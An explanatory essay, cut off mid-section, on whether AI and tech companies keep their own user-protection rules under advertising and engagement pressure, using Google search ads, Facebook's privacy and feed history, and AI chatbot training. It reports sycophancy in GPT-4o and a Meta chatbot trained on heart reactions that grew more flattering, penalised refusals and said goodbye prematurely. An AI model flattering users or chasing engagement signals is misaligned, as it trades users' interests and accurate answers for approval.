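# When an AI company's revenue depends on engagement or advertising: can its internal rules hold?

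## How advertising and engagement revenue can conflict with what users need

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies behind these assistants publish rules about how they will treat users, including some about money. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the rule "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI published it in January, a few weeks before the first advertisements appeared. A company writes such rules itself and can usually rewrite them. It may come to want to, because what brings in revenue often serves the user, but not always. For example, someone who asks which loan to take needs the best one, but a company that sells advertising to lenders earns more if the person picks an advertiser's loan.

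Much of the conflict involves engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent, clicks or return visits. One common measure is daily active users, the number of different people who use a product on a given day. High engagement can mean that a product is useful or that people find it hard to put down, and these measures don't distinguish between the two.

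### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business products, advertising, and usage fees from developers whose software calls OpenAI's models. A company can also take a commission when someone buys a product through its assistant. The mix differs between companies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveys what companies had publicly documented by May 2026. It reports labelled advertisements in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, in-assistant purchases at Perplexity, and a promise from Anthropic to carry no advertising.

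Each revenue source rewards something different. A flat monthly subscription rewards keeping people from cancelling. Heavy use raises the company's computing bill without adding revenue, so a subscriber who gets a good answer and leaves is profitable. But people cancel services they have stopped using, so even a company without advertising has reason to track return visits. Usage fees reward volume, since the company charges more for a long answer than a short one. Commissions reward completed purchases, especially of products that pay the highest commission. Advertising rewards views, clicks or sales, depending on what the advertiser has agreed to pay for.

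Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. Advertising is a way to earn money from the rest, and it has grown fast. Companies usually report this growth as an annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. ChatGPT's advertising passed a run rate of $100 million in March 2026 (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*) and $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives figures of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, an unusually good day for selling advertisements. OpenAI projects about $35 billion of total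 revenue for 2026. A run rate is not exactly comparable with a year's revenue, but advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, though a much larger part than it was in spring.

### A worked example

Advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

advertising revenue = users × conversations per user × ad load × price per ad

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users who each hold 20 conversations a month, or 2 billion conversations in total. If its ad load (the share of conversations that carry an advertisement) is 10% and advertisers pay 5 cents per advertisement, it shows 200 million advertisements and earns $10 million a month. Doubling the number of users, the conversations per user, the ad load or the price per advertisement would double revenue, but a ban on optimising for time spent applies only to conversations per user.

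| Factor | Invented figure | One way to raise it | Does a ban on optimising for time spent prevent this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | Open the free version in more countries | No |
| Conversations per user | 20 a month | End each answer with a hook for another question | Partly |
| Ad load | 10% | Allow advertisements on topics that had none | No |
| Price per ad | 5 cents | Match advertisements to more personal data | No |

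Time spent and the number of conversations can move in opposite directions. Suppose each user has 20 ten-minute conversations a month, and the company redesigns the product so that they have 40 four-minute conversations instead. Time spent falls from 200 minutes a month to 160, but revenue doubles because the number of conversations does.

OpenAI reported in August that most ChatGPT ad campaigns now use per-click bidding or bidding tuned to outcomes such as sales. When advertisers pay by the click, the average price of showing an ad is the chance of a click times the price per click. If 2% of viewers click and a click costs $2.50, each showing earns 5 cents. At 4% it earns 10 cents, even if nobody spends more time in the product. The company might reach 4% by showing people things they want, by making ads look more like answers, or by letting answers lean towards the advertised product. Preventing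 the last two takes other rules, such as OpenAI's answer independence rule, under which ads do not influence what ChatGPT says, or a placement rule, which specifies which conversations or pages may carry ads.

### Rewarding what can be measured

A company can see clicks and revenue the next morning, but it may not learn for years, if ever, whether its AI gave a user good advice about a loan. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which some results are easier to measure than others. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

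Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the opponents if the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours. In their starkest example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can simply ask for both speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care reduces the bonus, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

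That extreme answer depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable between tasks. If they are less interchangeable, the reward for the measured task should be weaker but need not disappear. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one helps both. How the result applies to AI companies depends on which of these cases holds. A more capable model probably raises both usefulness and return visits, but the two goals conflict when, for example, a model flatters users or gives an answer that leaves them needing to come back.

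Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer who cannot reward a hard-to-measure task can restrict the activities that compete with it, and that organisations often do this. A published rule against optimising for time spent is one such restriction, which the company uses because it cannot reliably measure usefulness and reward staff for it.

### How a metric gets into a model

The multitask argument concerns employees, but a language model also learns from rewards. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape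 how the finished model behaves. User-feedback training adjusts a model to produce more of the responses users approve of, which they show by giving a thumbs-up or choosing between two answers. Its best-known risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model for this reason in April 2025.

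Before a full release, the company runs an A/B test in which random groups of users get different versions and staff compare how the groups behave. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test is good for finding out which version people respond to, but it doesn't show why, and it leaves out anything the staff didn't think to measure.

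*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a business measure entered the training of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Engineers at Meta wanted a sign of user satisfaction and considered three reactions: hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. To choose, they checked how well a new user's first-day reactions predicted whether that person would still be active in the second week. Hearts were the best predictor. A heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% better odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team then trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which responses would earn a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

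In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, users gave 28% more hearts to the version with the heaviest weight on hearts than to the baseline, which received them on only about one message in a thousand. The tone became noticeably more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts gained 9.7% in hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness. Han and colleagues also found that their heart-predictor gave lower scores to refusals, including proper ones, and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye, the model began saying goodbye more often, in 2.8% of responses instead of 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished.

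Nobody in that sequence decided to exploit users. Hearts were a proxy metric, something measurable used in place of what a company says it wants, and choosing them because they track return visits looked like a sensible engineering decision. But it meant the company selected a training signal for its link to a commercial measure, and training on that signal changed the model's personality. The training run also showed a small version of the multitask problem. Hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but because the amount of training was fixed, putting more weight on one left less for the other.

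The case is weaker evidence that such training hooks people. Hearts correlate with return visits, but people who already like a chatbot will both leave hearts and come back. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which if anything shortens conversations. So training a model on a proxy for engagement can make it less useful without increasing engagement.

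Besides using the predictor in training, Han and colleagues recommend using it, together with other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten earlier versions, its scores tracked real changes in the rate of heart reactions very closely (a correlation of 0.95). A version that flattered users less would be at a disadvantage in the release decision.

### The case for advertising

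Advertising also benefits users, most importantly by paying for free access. If only subscribers could use capable assistants, most of the people who now use ChatGPT would have to pay or go without.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company with no competitors. Each consumer places some value θ, between 0 and 1, on the quality of the service, and the company cannot see it. If the company offers a decent cheap plan, people who would have paid for the premium plan switch down to it unless the company lowers the premium price. Economists account for this lost revenue with a "virtual value", θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ), where F(θ) is the share of consumers with values below θ and f(θ) is how densely consumers cluster at θ. A company that earns money only from subscriptions offers nothing to consumers whose virtual value is negative. If values are spread evenly between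 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2θ − 1, so the company does not serve the lower half of consumers. Advertising brings in money from these people too, which can make serving them worthwhile.

Some users lose in the same model. Plans with some advertising are worse than they would be under pure subscription. This gives premium subscribers a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues also find cases where a moderate cap on advertising leaves consumers better off in total than either no limit or a complete ban. This result is for a hypothetical monopolist and assumes that better answers make advertisements more valuable. That assumption is reasonable, because an assistant that understands a request well can also match an advertisement to it well. Where it holds, advertising revenue gives a company a reason to improve its free product.

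The other argument is that a company that cheats its users will lose their trust, and some of them will leave. This reduces the number of users and conversations in the revenue equation for as long as they stay away. On this view, a rule that protects users also protects long-term profit, so the company will keep it out of self-interest.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on Google's search advertising, studied "ads blindness", the way people gradually learn to ignore advertisements (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* traced it to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked. Ordinary A/B tests tend to end before this learning becomes visible. More advertisements raise revenue at first, but their average quality drops, people look and click less, and the company ends up with less money, according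 to the blogger glinden's summary of the finding (*Focus on the Long-term*, 2022). Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by half. Measuring such slow effects takes a group of users whom the company leaves out of its changes for a long time. Facebook keeps such a holdout group to track the combined effect of its thousands of daily tests (Collis, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

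The trust argument carries over to assistants only in part, because it depends on people noticing bad advertisements. Qiu and Mei review experiments in which users often failed to detect advertisements woven into a chatbot's answers, and could rate such answers as at least as helpful as ones without advertising. A user who never learns that advertising influenced an answer has no reason to leave. The risk of losing users therefore gives a company good reason to avoid clutter and obvious intrusion, but much less reason to avoid hidden influence. The company must also be patient, because it gains the revenue before it loses the users.

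Early evidence doesn't settle whether advertisements drive users away. In a survey of 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, Xu and colleagues found that 64.6% considered advertisements in assistants' responses unacceptable and only 4.2% considered them acceptable. After advertisements arrived, OpenAI told Babu that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics". People can easily object to advertisements without giving up the product, so the small survey is weak evidence about who would leave. OpenAI's measure covers labelled advertisements six weeks after they began, so it doesn't show the effects of unlabelled advertising or any long-term effects.

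### How a rule fails, and how to tell that it held

Suppose an AI company bans advertisements in conversations about health, then comes under pressure to show more advertisements. It could repeal, narrow or bypass the rule. Repeal is the simplest, and anyone with a copy of the old policy page can see that the rule has gone. To narrow the rule, the company could keep the promise on the page but change a definition elsewhere so that diet, sleep and supplements count as "lifestyle" rather than health. To bypass it, the company could keep health conversations free of advertisements but use what people said in them to choose the advertisements they see the next day, when they ask about holidays. This obeys the text of the rule but produces the effect it was meant to prevent. Outsiders can detect narrowing by reading closely, but to detect a bypass they need evidence about how the system uses data,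 which they seldom have.

Showing that a rule held is harder than showing that it failed. The rule's text and the definitions it relies on should be unchanged. The product's behaviour should match the text, preferably as confirmed by someone outside the company. Obeying the rule should also have cost the company money at least once. Otherwise, a rule that has lasted for years may only have forbidden something the company didn't want to do.

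If advertisements in health conversations would raise the invented assistant's overall ad load from 10% to 12%, the rule against them costs the company $2 million a month. A company that worked out that figure and still declined the advertisements would have given up revenue to keep its rule. Google's cut to mobile advertising would not count in the same way, even though it reduced revenue in the short run, because the company's own researchers had concluded that showing fewer advertisements made business sense. Companies make calculations like the $2 million one internally, and these tend to reach the public through lawsuits, leaks and former employees. For many rules, then, the public record contains no case in which the company had to choose between the rule and revenue.

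## Google Search: keeping paid and unpaid results apart since 1998

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote about the conflict between the interests of advertisers and users before Google sold any ads. As doctoral students at Stanford, they described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix they predicted that "advertising funded search engines will be inherently biased towards the advertisers". They gave the example of a search for "cellular phone", where the prototype's top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study came first because of PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have difficulty justifying that result to those companies.

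Brin and Page worried most about bias that nobody would notice. Open Text, an earlier search engine, had reportedly sold top positions in its results. This caused an uproar, even though, according to Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review*, Open Text marked the paid listings clearly and kept them separate, as search engines commonly do today. A search engine could instead add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies, and Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate that because even experts found search engines hard to evaluate. They had already noticed that a major search engine left a large airline's homepage out of the results for the airline's name, a search on which the airline had bought an expensive ad. They concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine "in the academic realm".

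Google became a company instead, and in October 2000 it launched AdWords, a self-service advertising program that placed text-only links to the right of the results. Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000) reported that an older premium program already placed sponsored links above the results. Meanwhile, a competitor called GoTo was selling each of its results to the highest bidder.

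Google's rule had two parts, which Page set out in the *Founders' IPO Letter* when the company went public in 2004. Google did not accept payment for its search results, "or for inclusion or more frequent updating", and it labelled its advertising clearly. He compared this to a well-run newspaper. Google makes the same commitments in *Ten things we know to be true*, which says that placement in its search results "is never sold to anyone" and that advertising is "clearly marked as such". The company invites readers to hold it to the list.

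At the time, websites could pay some search engines to review them sooner or visit them more often. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described this practice, called payment for inclusion, in *Commercial Alert Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies* (2002). They also cited a survey in which 60% of internet users did not know that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. The staff told the companies to mark paid rankings clearly but did not recommend formal action.

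### From coloured boxes to small print

Google's early ad labels relied on colour. Ads at the top of the page sat in a blue box until Google (2007) announced a switch to yellow. Google also made only the ad's top line clickable, where previously a click anywhere in the box had counted. That presumably reduced accidental clicks, so not every redesign favoured revenue. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* lists the later changes.

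| Year | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Yellow background in place of blue |
| 2008 | Green background, briefly, then yellow again |
| 2010 | Violet background |
| 2011 | Yellow background again |
| 2013 | Paler yellow background |
| 2014 | No background; a small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
| 2016 | Green "Ad" label, matching the green of web addresses on the page |
| 2017 | Green text with a thin green border |
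| 2019 | On phones, a black "Ad" label with no border |
| 2020 | The same black label on desktop computers |

Each step was small. Over thirteen years, though, Google went from a coloured box around the ads to a two-letter word beside each one.

Search Engine Land asked the FTC to review compliance with its 2002 guidance, arguing in *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the industry had either forgotten the guidance or was ignoring it. In 2013 FTC staff wrote to Google, six other general search engines and 17 specialised ones, warning that paid results had become harder to distinguish and that failing to distinguish them clearly could be deceptive. They suggested more prominent shading, a prominent border, or both. At the end of that year Google removed its shading, one of the two cues the staff had specifically recommended. Google had not plainly violated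 anything, because the letters were guidance and allowed for labels and other visual cues.

Google has tested whether people can tell ads from results. Search Engine Land's *Official* reports that when Google changed its ad label from yellow to green in 2016, it told the site that the new colour had made no difference to users' ability to distinguish the two. A test like this compares a label only with the one before it. If a third of users had missed the yellow label and a third had missed the green one, Google would have found no difference. A company could pass such a test before every redesign without knowing how many people mistake ads for results.

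In its 2020 redesign, Google put each website's icon beside its unpaid results and a black "Ad" label in the same spot beside paid ones. SiliconANGLE's *After a backlash, Google changes course on search results redesign* (2020) described the two as "almost identical". Google told Search Engine Land that early desktop tests had been positive and that the design helped phone users see where information came from. Following widespread criticism, it removed the icons from unpaid desktop results about eleven days after introducing them. Fox Business' *Google backtracks on new Search results design after backlash* reported that Google kept the "Ad" label, as well as the whole design on phones.

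Evidence on whether the redesign brought more ad clicks is mixed. Digiday's *Google’s latest search results change further blurs what’s an ad* gives figures from NordicClick, an advertising agency that compared the weeks before and after for four clients. Click rates on the clients' desktop ads rose by 4% to 10.5%. On phones, where the design had not recently changed, click rates fell slightly, so a general rise in demand is a less likely explanation. But a consultant with 50 clients found hardly any change, and another agency noticed none.

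Digiday also describes a small trial that Bill Hartzer, a search consultant, ran over three days in May 2019. Hartzer gave his own website an icon that read "Ad", so that its unpaid search result looked like an advertisement. The result drew fewer clicks. A three-day trial on one website can't establish much, but it suggests that some people read the label and avoid results that carry it. If so, Google earns more when fewer people notice the label.

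Labels have become more prominent since then. Google moved to a bold "Sponsored" on its own line (Search Engine Land, *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*). In October 2025 it began grouping text ads under a larger "Sponsored results" heading that stays visible as people scroll. It also added a button that hides the group, but users reach it only after scrolling past the ads (Android Authority, *Google Search now lets you hide sponsored results, kind of*, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Officially Launches Grouped Ad Label For Search Ads* predicted that the new format would increase ad clicks. Google has kept the same promise to mark advertising clearly throughout these changes.

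### Ad load and the emails of 2019

Google's promises about the number of ads were weaker still. In *Ten things we know to be true*, it allows ads only where they are relevant, so some searches might carry none. By January 2007, the journalist John Battelle was complaining of an "increasing creep in the number of ads" in *For What It’s Worth* (Battelle, 2007). Internal emails from February 2019 show that the question of how many ads to run remained unsettled even after Google decided to halve its mobile ad load.

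The emails became public in 2023 at the trial of United States v. Google, in which the Justice Department accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. The longest thread is *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019). It began after a finance meeting on 1 February, where the search team was asked for about three million more daily active users on desktop in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a senior member of the team, refused to agree to the target because he had no way to produce a precise number of users. He wrote that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

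Nick Fox, another search executive, explained the dispute by comparing Google to a factory. The ads team controlled the price of each widget and the search team controlled the quantity, and the ads team felt that only one side was trying to maximise revenue. Fox thought the search team's approach had served it well. The ads team's approach, he wrote, had made revenue grow strongly but had also filled "2.5 screens" with ads in phone searches. This was an insider's example, not an average, but on such a page a person would scroll through more than two screens before reaching the first unpaid result.

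When search improves, people may need fewer searches. Thakur compared Google to a shopping mall that wants people to visit often but also to find things quickly, which means they look at fewer products on each trip. The company was nevertheless about to adopt a goal of raising commercial searches by 2% in 2019. A colleague had the number removed from the published goal because she feared a leak would raise investors' expectations. Fox still wanted to know why the team had moved away from the number.

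On 5 February advertising executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well short of its target. In *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), Jerry Dischler of the ads team asked the search and Chrome teams for one person each to investigate why searches were growing more slowly than forecast. The emergency would end once the numbers had matched the forecast for at least a week and planned revenue launches were on track. Dischler asked the recipients to keep the message to themselves because the figures were not public and, he wrote, "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry" about revenue.

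The next morning, Ben Gomes, the head of search, replied to his own colleagues that they were "getting too close to the money". He was willing to have his team investigate lost searches, but not lost revenue.

According to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), the emergency ended in mid-March, but Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, told Gomes that searches remained weak and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted an angry reply saying that his team could easily get more searches by harming users, for instance by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. He never sent it, and testified that Google would never have done such things. The two men agreed to stop using the number of searches as a metric and to measure groups of searches instead. Gomes left the job about a year later, and by the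 time of the trial Raghavan ran both search and advertising.

Google replied to the disclosures that "the organic results you see in search are not affected by our ads systems". Nothing in these emails contradicts that, since they concern how many searches people make and what search staff work on, not the order of results. But the order of results also depends on what engineers have time to improve. Gomes complained in the same draft that most of the search team's staffing had gone to growth projects and that Google might be neglecting research. Advertising can affect unpaid results in this way without anyone paying for a position.

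The draft is also some of the best evidence that Google kept to its standards under pressure. In a year when the company badly wanted more searches, Gomes listed ways to get them, and by his account nobody considered using those methods. His testimony deserves somewhat less weight because he was a witness for Google, but the draft dates from 2019, long before the trial.

### Raising prices without changing the page

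Google could also earn more from the ads it already showed by raising their prices. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had used its monopoly power to charge "supracompetitive" prices for text ads, above what competition would have allowed. The Justice Department's trial presentation, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quotes the finding. In a passage reproduced by AdExchanger, Mehta wrote that Google had done this through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions". He saw no apparent limit on the prices except protests from advertisers and bad publicity. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, though growth in searches also contributed.

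A change in auction rules can raise ad prices even when nobody bids more. In a simplified auction, a search engine scores each ad by multiplying its bid per click by its estimated chance of a click, and charges the winner just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up.

| | Bid per click | Estimated chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | $10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Runner-up | $8 | 5% | 0.40 |

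The winner pays 0.40 ÷ 0.10, or $4 a click. If the search engine changes its formula so that the runner-up's 5% counts as 7%, the runner-up's score becomes 0.56 and the winner pays $5.60. Revenue per click rises by 40%, while the ad, its position and its label stay the same.

A person searching would notice nothing, and Google would break neither of its promises to users. Advertisers bear the cost at first, and perhaps their customers do later. Google had a way to raise revenue without breaking its ban on selling unpaid positions, which matters when judging that ban.

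### Why the ban on selling positions lasted

The ban appears to have held for more than two decades. Its substance has not changed since 2004, and government lawyers with access to internal email confronted Gomes with evidence of revenue pressure, but not with evidence that Google had sold a position in its results. This isn't conclusive, since the small hidden bonus that Brin and Page described would be hard to detect from outside. The ban covers only payment, so it doesn't stop Google from favouring its own services, which Qiu and Mei treat as a separate kind of commercial influence.

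The rule against selling positions in search results may have survived because it is precise: a company either paid for its position or didn't. To sell one, Google would have to make an offer, send a bill and alter the ranking, and many people inside and outside the company would know. The requirement that ads be "clearly marked" has no such boundary. A designer can make a label slightly paler and sincerely believe that it is still clear, and the next designer starts from the paler label.

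Another pair of promises from 2004 fits this explanation. In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page promised precisely that Google would not give investors earnings forecasts, and vaguely that it would focus on the long term. He wrote that managers distracted by short-term targets were as pointless as "a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". In 2019 someone at Google was still removing numbers from company goals to avoid raising investors' expectations, while the ads team was holding emergency meetings three times a week to rescue the quarter's results.

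But a precisely worded promise can still go out of date. In *Ten things we know to be true*, Google also states that advertising is "always clearly identified as a 'Sponsored Link'". Google used the label "Ad" for years and now uses "Sponsored results", so that sentence is no longer accurate. The exact words of the label mattered little, and nobody seems to have defended them.

The more serious rival explanation is that the ban on selling unpaid rankings cost Google little. Google could sell the space above the first unpaid result instead of the result itself. An advertiser who buys the top of a phone screen gets most of what a sold ranking would provide, and fewer people reach the unpaid results below, though their order is still not for sale. Higher auction prices further reduced the need to sell rankings. On this account, the ban survived partly because Google could instead show more ads,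 change how it labelled them and earn more from each one.

Both explanations are probably right. Because the ban was precise, it was the most embarrassing rule to break, so Google looked for revenue elsewhere and found plenty. Google never faced strict limits on the number and appearance of ads, so we don't know whether the ban would have survived if it had.

### Ads around AI answers

Google now places AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, on its search pages. Ads from existing search and shopping campaigns can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside these summaries, according to Qiu and Mei. Google chooses the ads with its existing auction systems. It has gone further in mixing ads with answers than ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which place ads below the answer. Google is also building shopping features into AI Mode, its conversational form of search, though Qiu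 and Mei found no documented advertising product in its separate Gemini app.

Google limits the number of ads by saying that people will "never see more than four text ads in a grouping". This is precise, but it applies only to the size of each group. A page can carry one group at the top and another at the bottom, as well as shopping ads, and the limit doesn't cover the share of searches that carry ads. Google could therefore show far more ads without breaking it.

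The ban on selling positions is harder to apply here. A list of links has a first place and a second place, and a company either paid for one or didn't. A summary has no positions. It can mention a product early or late, warmly or coolly, or leave out a competitor. Qiu and Mei offer a definition that covers all of these cases. They measure commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

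The first term is the probability that the system recommends product x to user u in context c under a commercial intervention π, such as a payment. The second is the probability without it. For unpaid search results, Google's old ban amounts to a promise that the difference is zero when π is a payment.

Qiu and Mei know of no system in public use that openly auctions space within the generated text, and they describe Google's ads as a paid feature of the search page. If Google extended its ban to the wording of the summaries, checking compliance would require comparing many answers generated with and without the payment. Outsiders can count the ads around a summary, but they can't make this comparison because they can't run Google's system without the advertiser's payment.

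## Facebook: user votes, privacy promises and the ranking of the feed

Google always kept the power to rewrite its own rules, but in February 2009 Facebook (whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021) offered to share that power with its users. A change to its terms of use had just set off protests about who controlled the information people posted. Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on proposed policy changes and vote on those that drew enough interest. A vote would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

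The offer did not cover most of what Facebook did. Users could vote on policies, such as a document about their data, but not on the products that had to comply with them. They had no vote on how the site chose which posts to show them. Simon Davies of Privacy International, a campaign group, applauded the plan but warned that "the devil will be in the detail".

In the first vote, in April 2009, more than 600,000 of Facebook's 200 million users took part, far short of the 60 million needed. Nearly three-quarters of them backed the new documents. *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009) reported that Facebook adopted the documents despite the low turnout. This was an easy decision for Facebook, since it had proposed them itself.

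By 2012 a proposal needed more than 7,000 substantive comments to trigger a vote, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). That June, 342,632 people took part in a vote. In November Facebook proposed to abolish voting, saying the system encouraged people to post many comments instead of good ones. The Daily Dot (2012) reported that the proposal attracted more than 20,000 comments, so Facebook had to put it to a vote.

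*Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. But Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result needed over 300 million votes. Facebook treated the vote as advisory and adopted its proposed changes.

Facebook had kept the terms of its promise, but none of the three votes came near the turnout threshold, so the promise never forced it to do anything it didn't want to do. The threshold was a percentage of users, so it rose by about 240 million votes in under four years as the site grew. The low turnout may mean that most users didn't care about the policies, which is a reasonable argument for ending the votes. No public evidence shows that Facebook ended them to protect revenue.

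### Privacy promises before and after an FTC order

By the time of the last vote, Facebook's privacy promises were also subject to a legal order. In November 2011 the FTC issued an eight-count complaint. Facebook had told users that it would not share their personal information with advertisers, but according to the complaint it did. It had also said that outside apps would get only the information they needed to run, but they could get nearly all of a user's personal data. In December 2009, ten months after inviting users to help govern the site, Facebook made friends lists public without warning, including lists users may have marked as private.

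Another count is an example of a bypass. Users could limit information to "Friends Only", but the apps their friends used could still collect it.

Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the FTC finalised its order in August 2012. The order banned false statements about privacy and required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their settings and to undergo an independent audit every two years for 20 years. The FTC could now enforce a promise that Facebook could previously have rewritten.

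Seven years later the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order almost from the beginning. In May 2012 Facebook had added a notice to its main privacy page explaining that friends' apps could receive a user's information. The FTC alleged that Facebook removed the notice four months after the order became final, while the sharing continued. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps. But it told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and according to the complaint some sharing lasted until at least June 2018.

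Two of the FTC's allegations concern money directly. The first is that Facebook asked people for their phone numbers as a security measure and also used the numbers for advertising, without saying so. The second is that when app developers broke its rules, Facebook often based its response on whether it benefited financially from the developer. The Commission's majority repeated the second allegation in its own statement, writing that Facebook had "allowed financial considerations to affect decisions" about enforcement (FTC, 2019).

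Facebook paid $5 billion to settle, almost 20 times the previous largest privacy penalty. That was about 33 days' revenue, based on its 2018 total of $55.8 billion. The new order created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and requires Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company complies, with possible criminal penalties for a false certificate. It also bans using phone numbers that users provided for security to target advertising. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Because Facebook settled, no court tested the allegations, but they came from a yearlong investigation with access to evidence that no user or journalist had.

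### The 2018 change to the feed

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised scroll of posts from friends, groups and publishers where people spend most of their time on the site. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall, and said that this would be better for users and, in the long term, for the business.

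Facebook (2018) announced at the end of January that changes it had already made, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was a drop of about 5%, according to WGBH (2018), or about two minutes a day for each daily user. Daily active users worldwide rose over the same quarter from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion. Computerworld noted that they fell from 185 million to 184 million in the United States and Canada, before the January change to the feed had taken effect.

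Few companies that sell advertising have announced such a large cut in use and called it good news. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large collection of internal documents that describe a second motive. Without them, the episode would be strong evidence that Facebook put a principle ahead of engagement.

Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, and the company quickly drew up a plan that December. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Teams never fully explained the decline, but they concluded that video and other professional content was probably crowding out posts by ordinary people. Research on well-being also favoured talking to friends over passive viewing, so encouraging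 interaction between friends served both engagement and well-being. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

Facebook measured meaningful social interactions, or MSI, with points. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text was worth 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The system arranged each person's feed to produce as many points as possible. The example below uses two invented posts and leaves out the multipliers.

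| Interaction | Points each | Holiday photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 (200 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (50 points) | 30 (150 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 25 (750 points) |
| Total | | 310 points | 940 points |

The photo gets more than twice as many responses but only a third of the score. The formula favours whatever makes people type, rather than anger as such, and arguments make people type a great deal.

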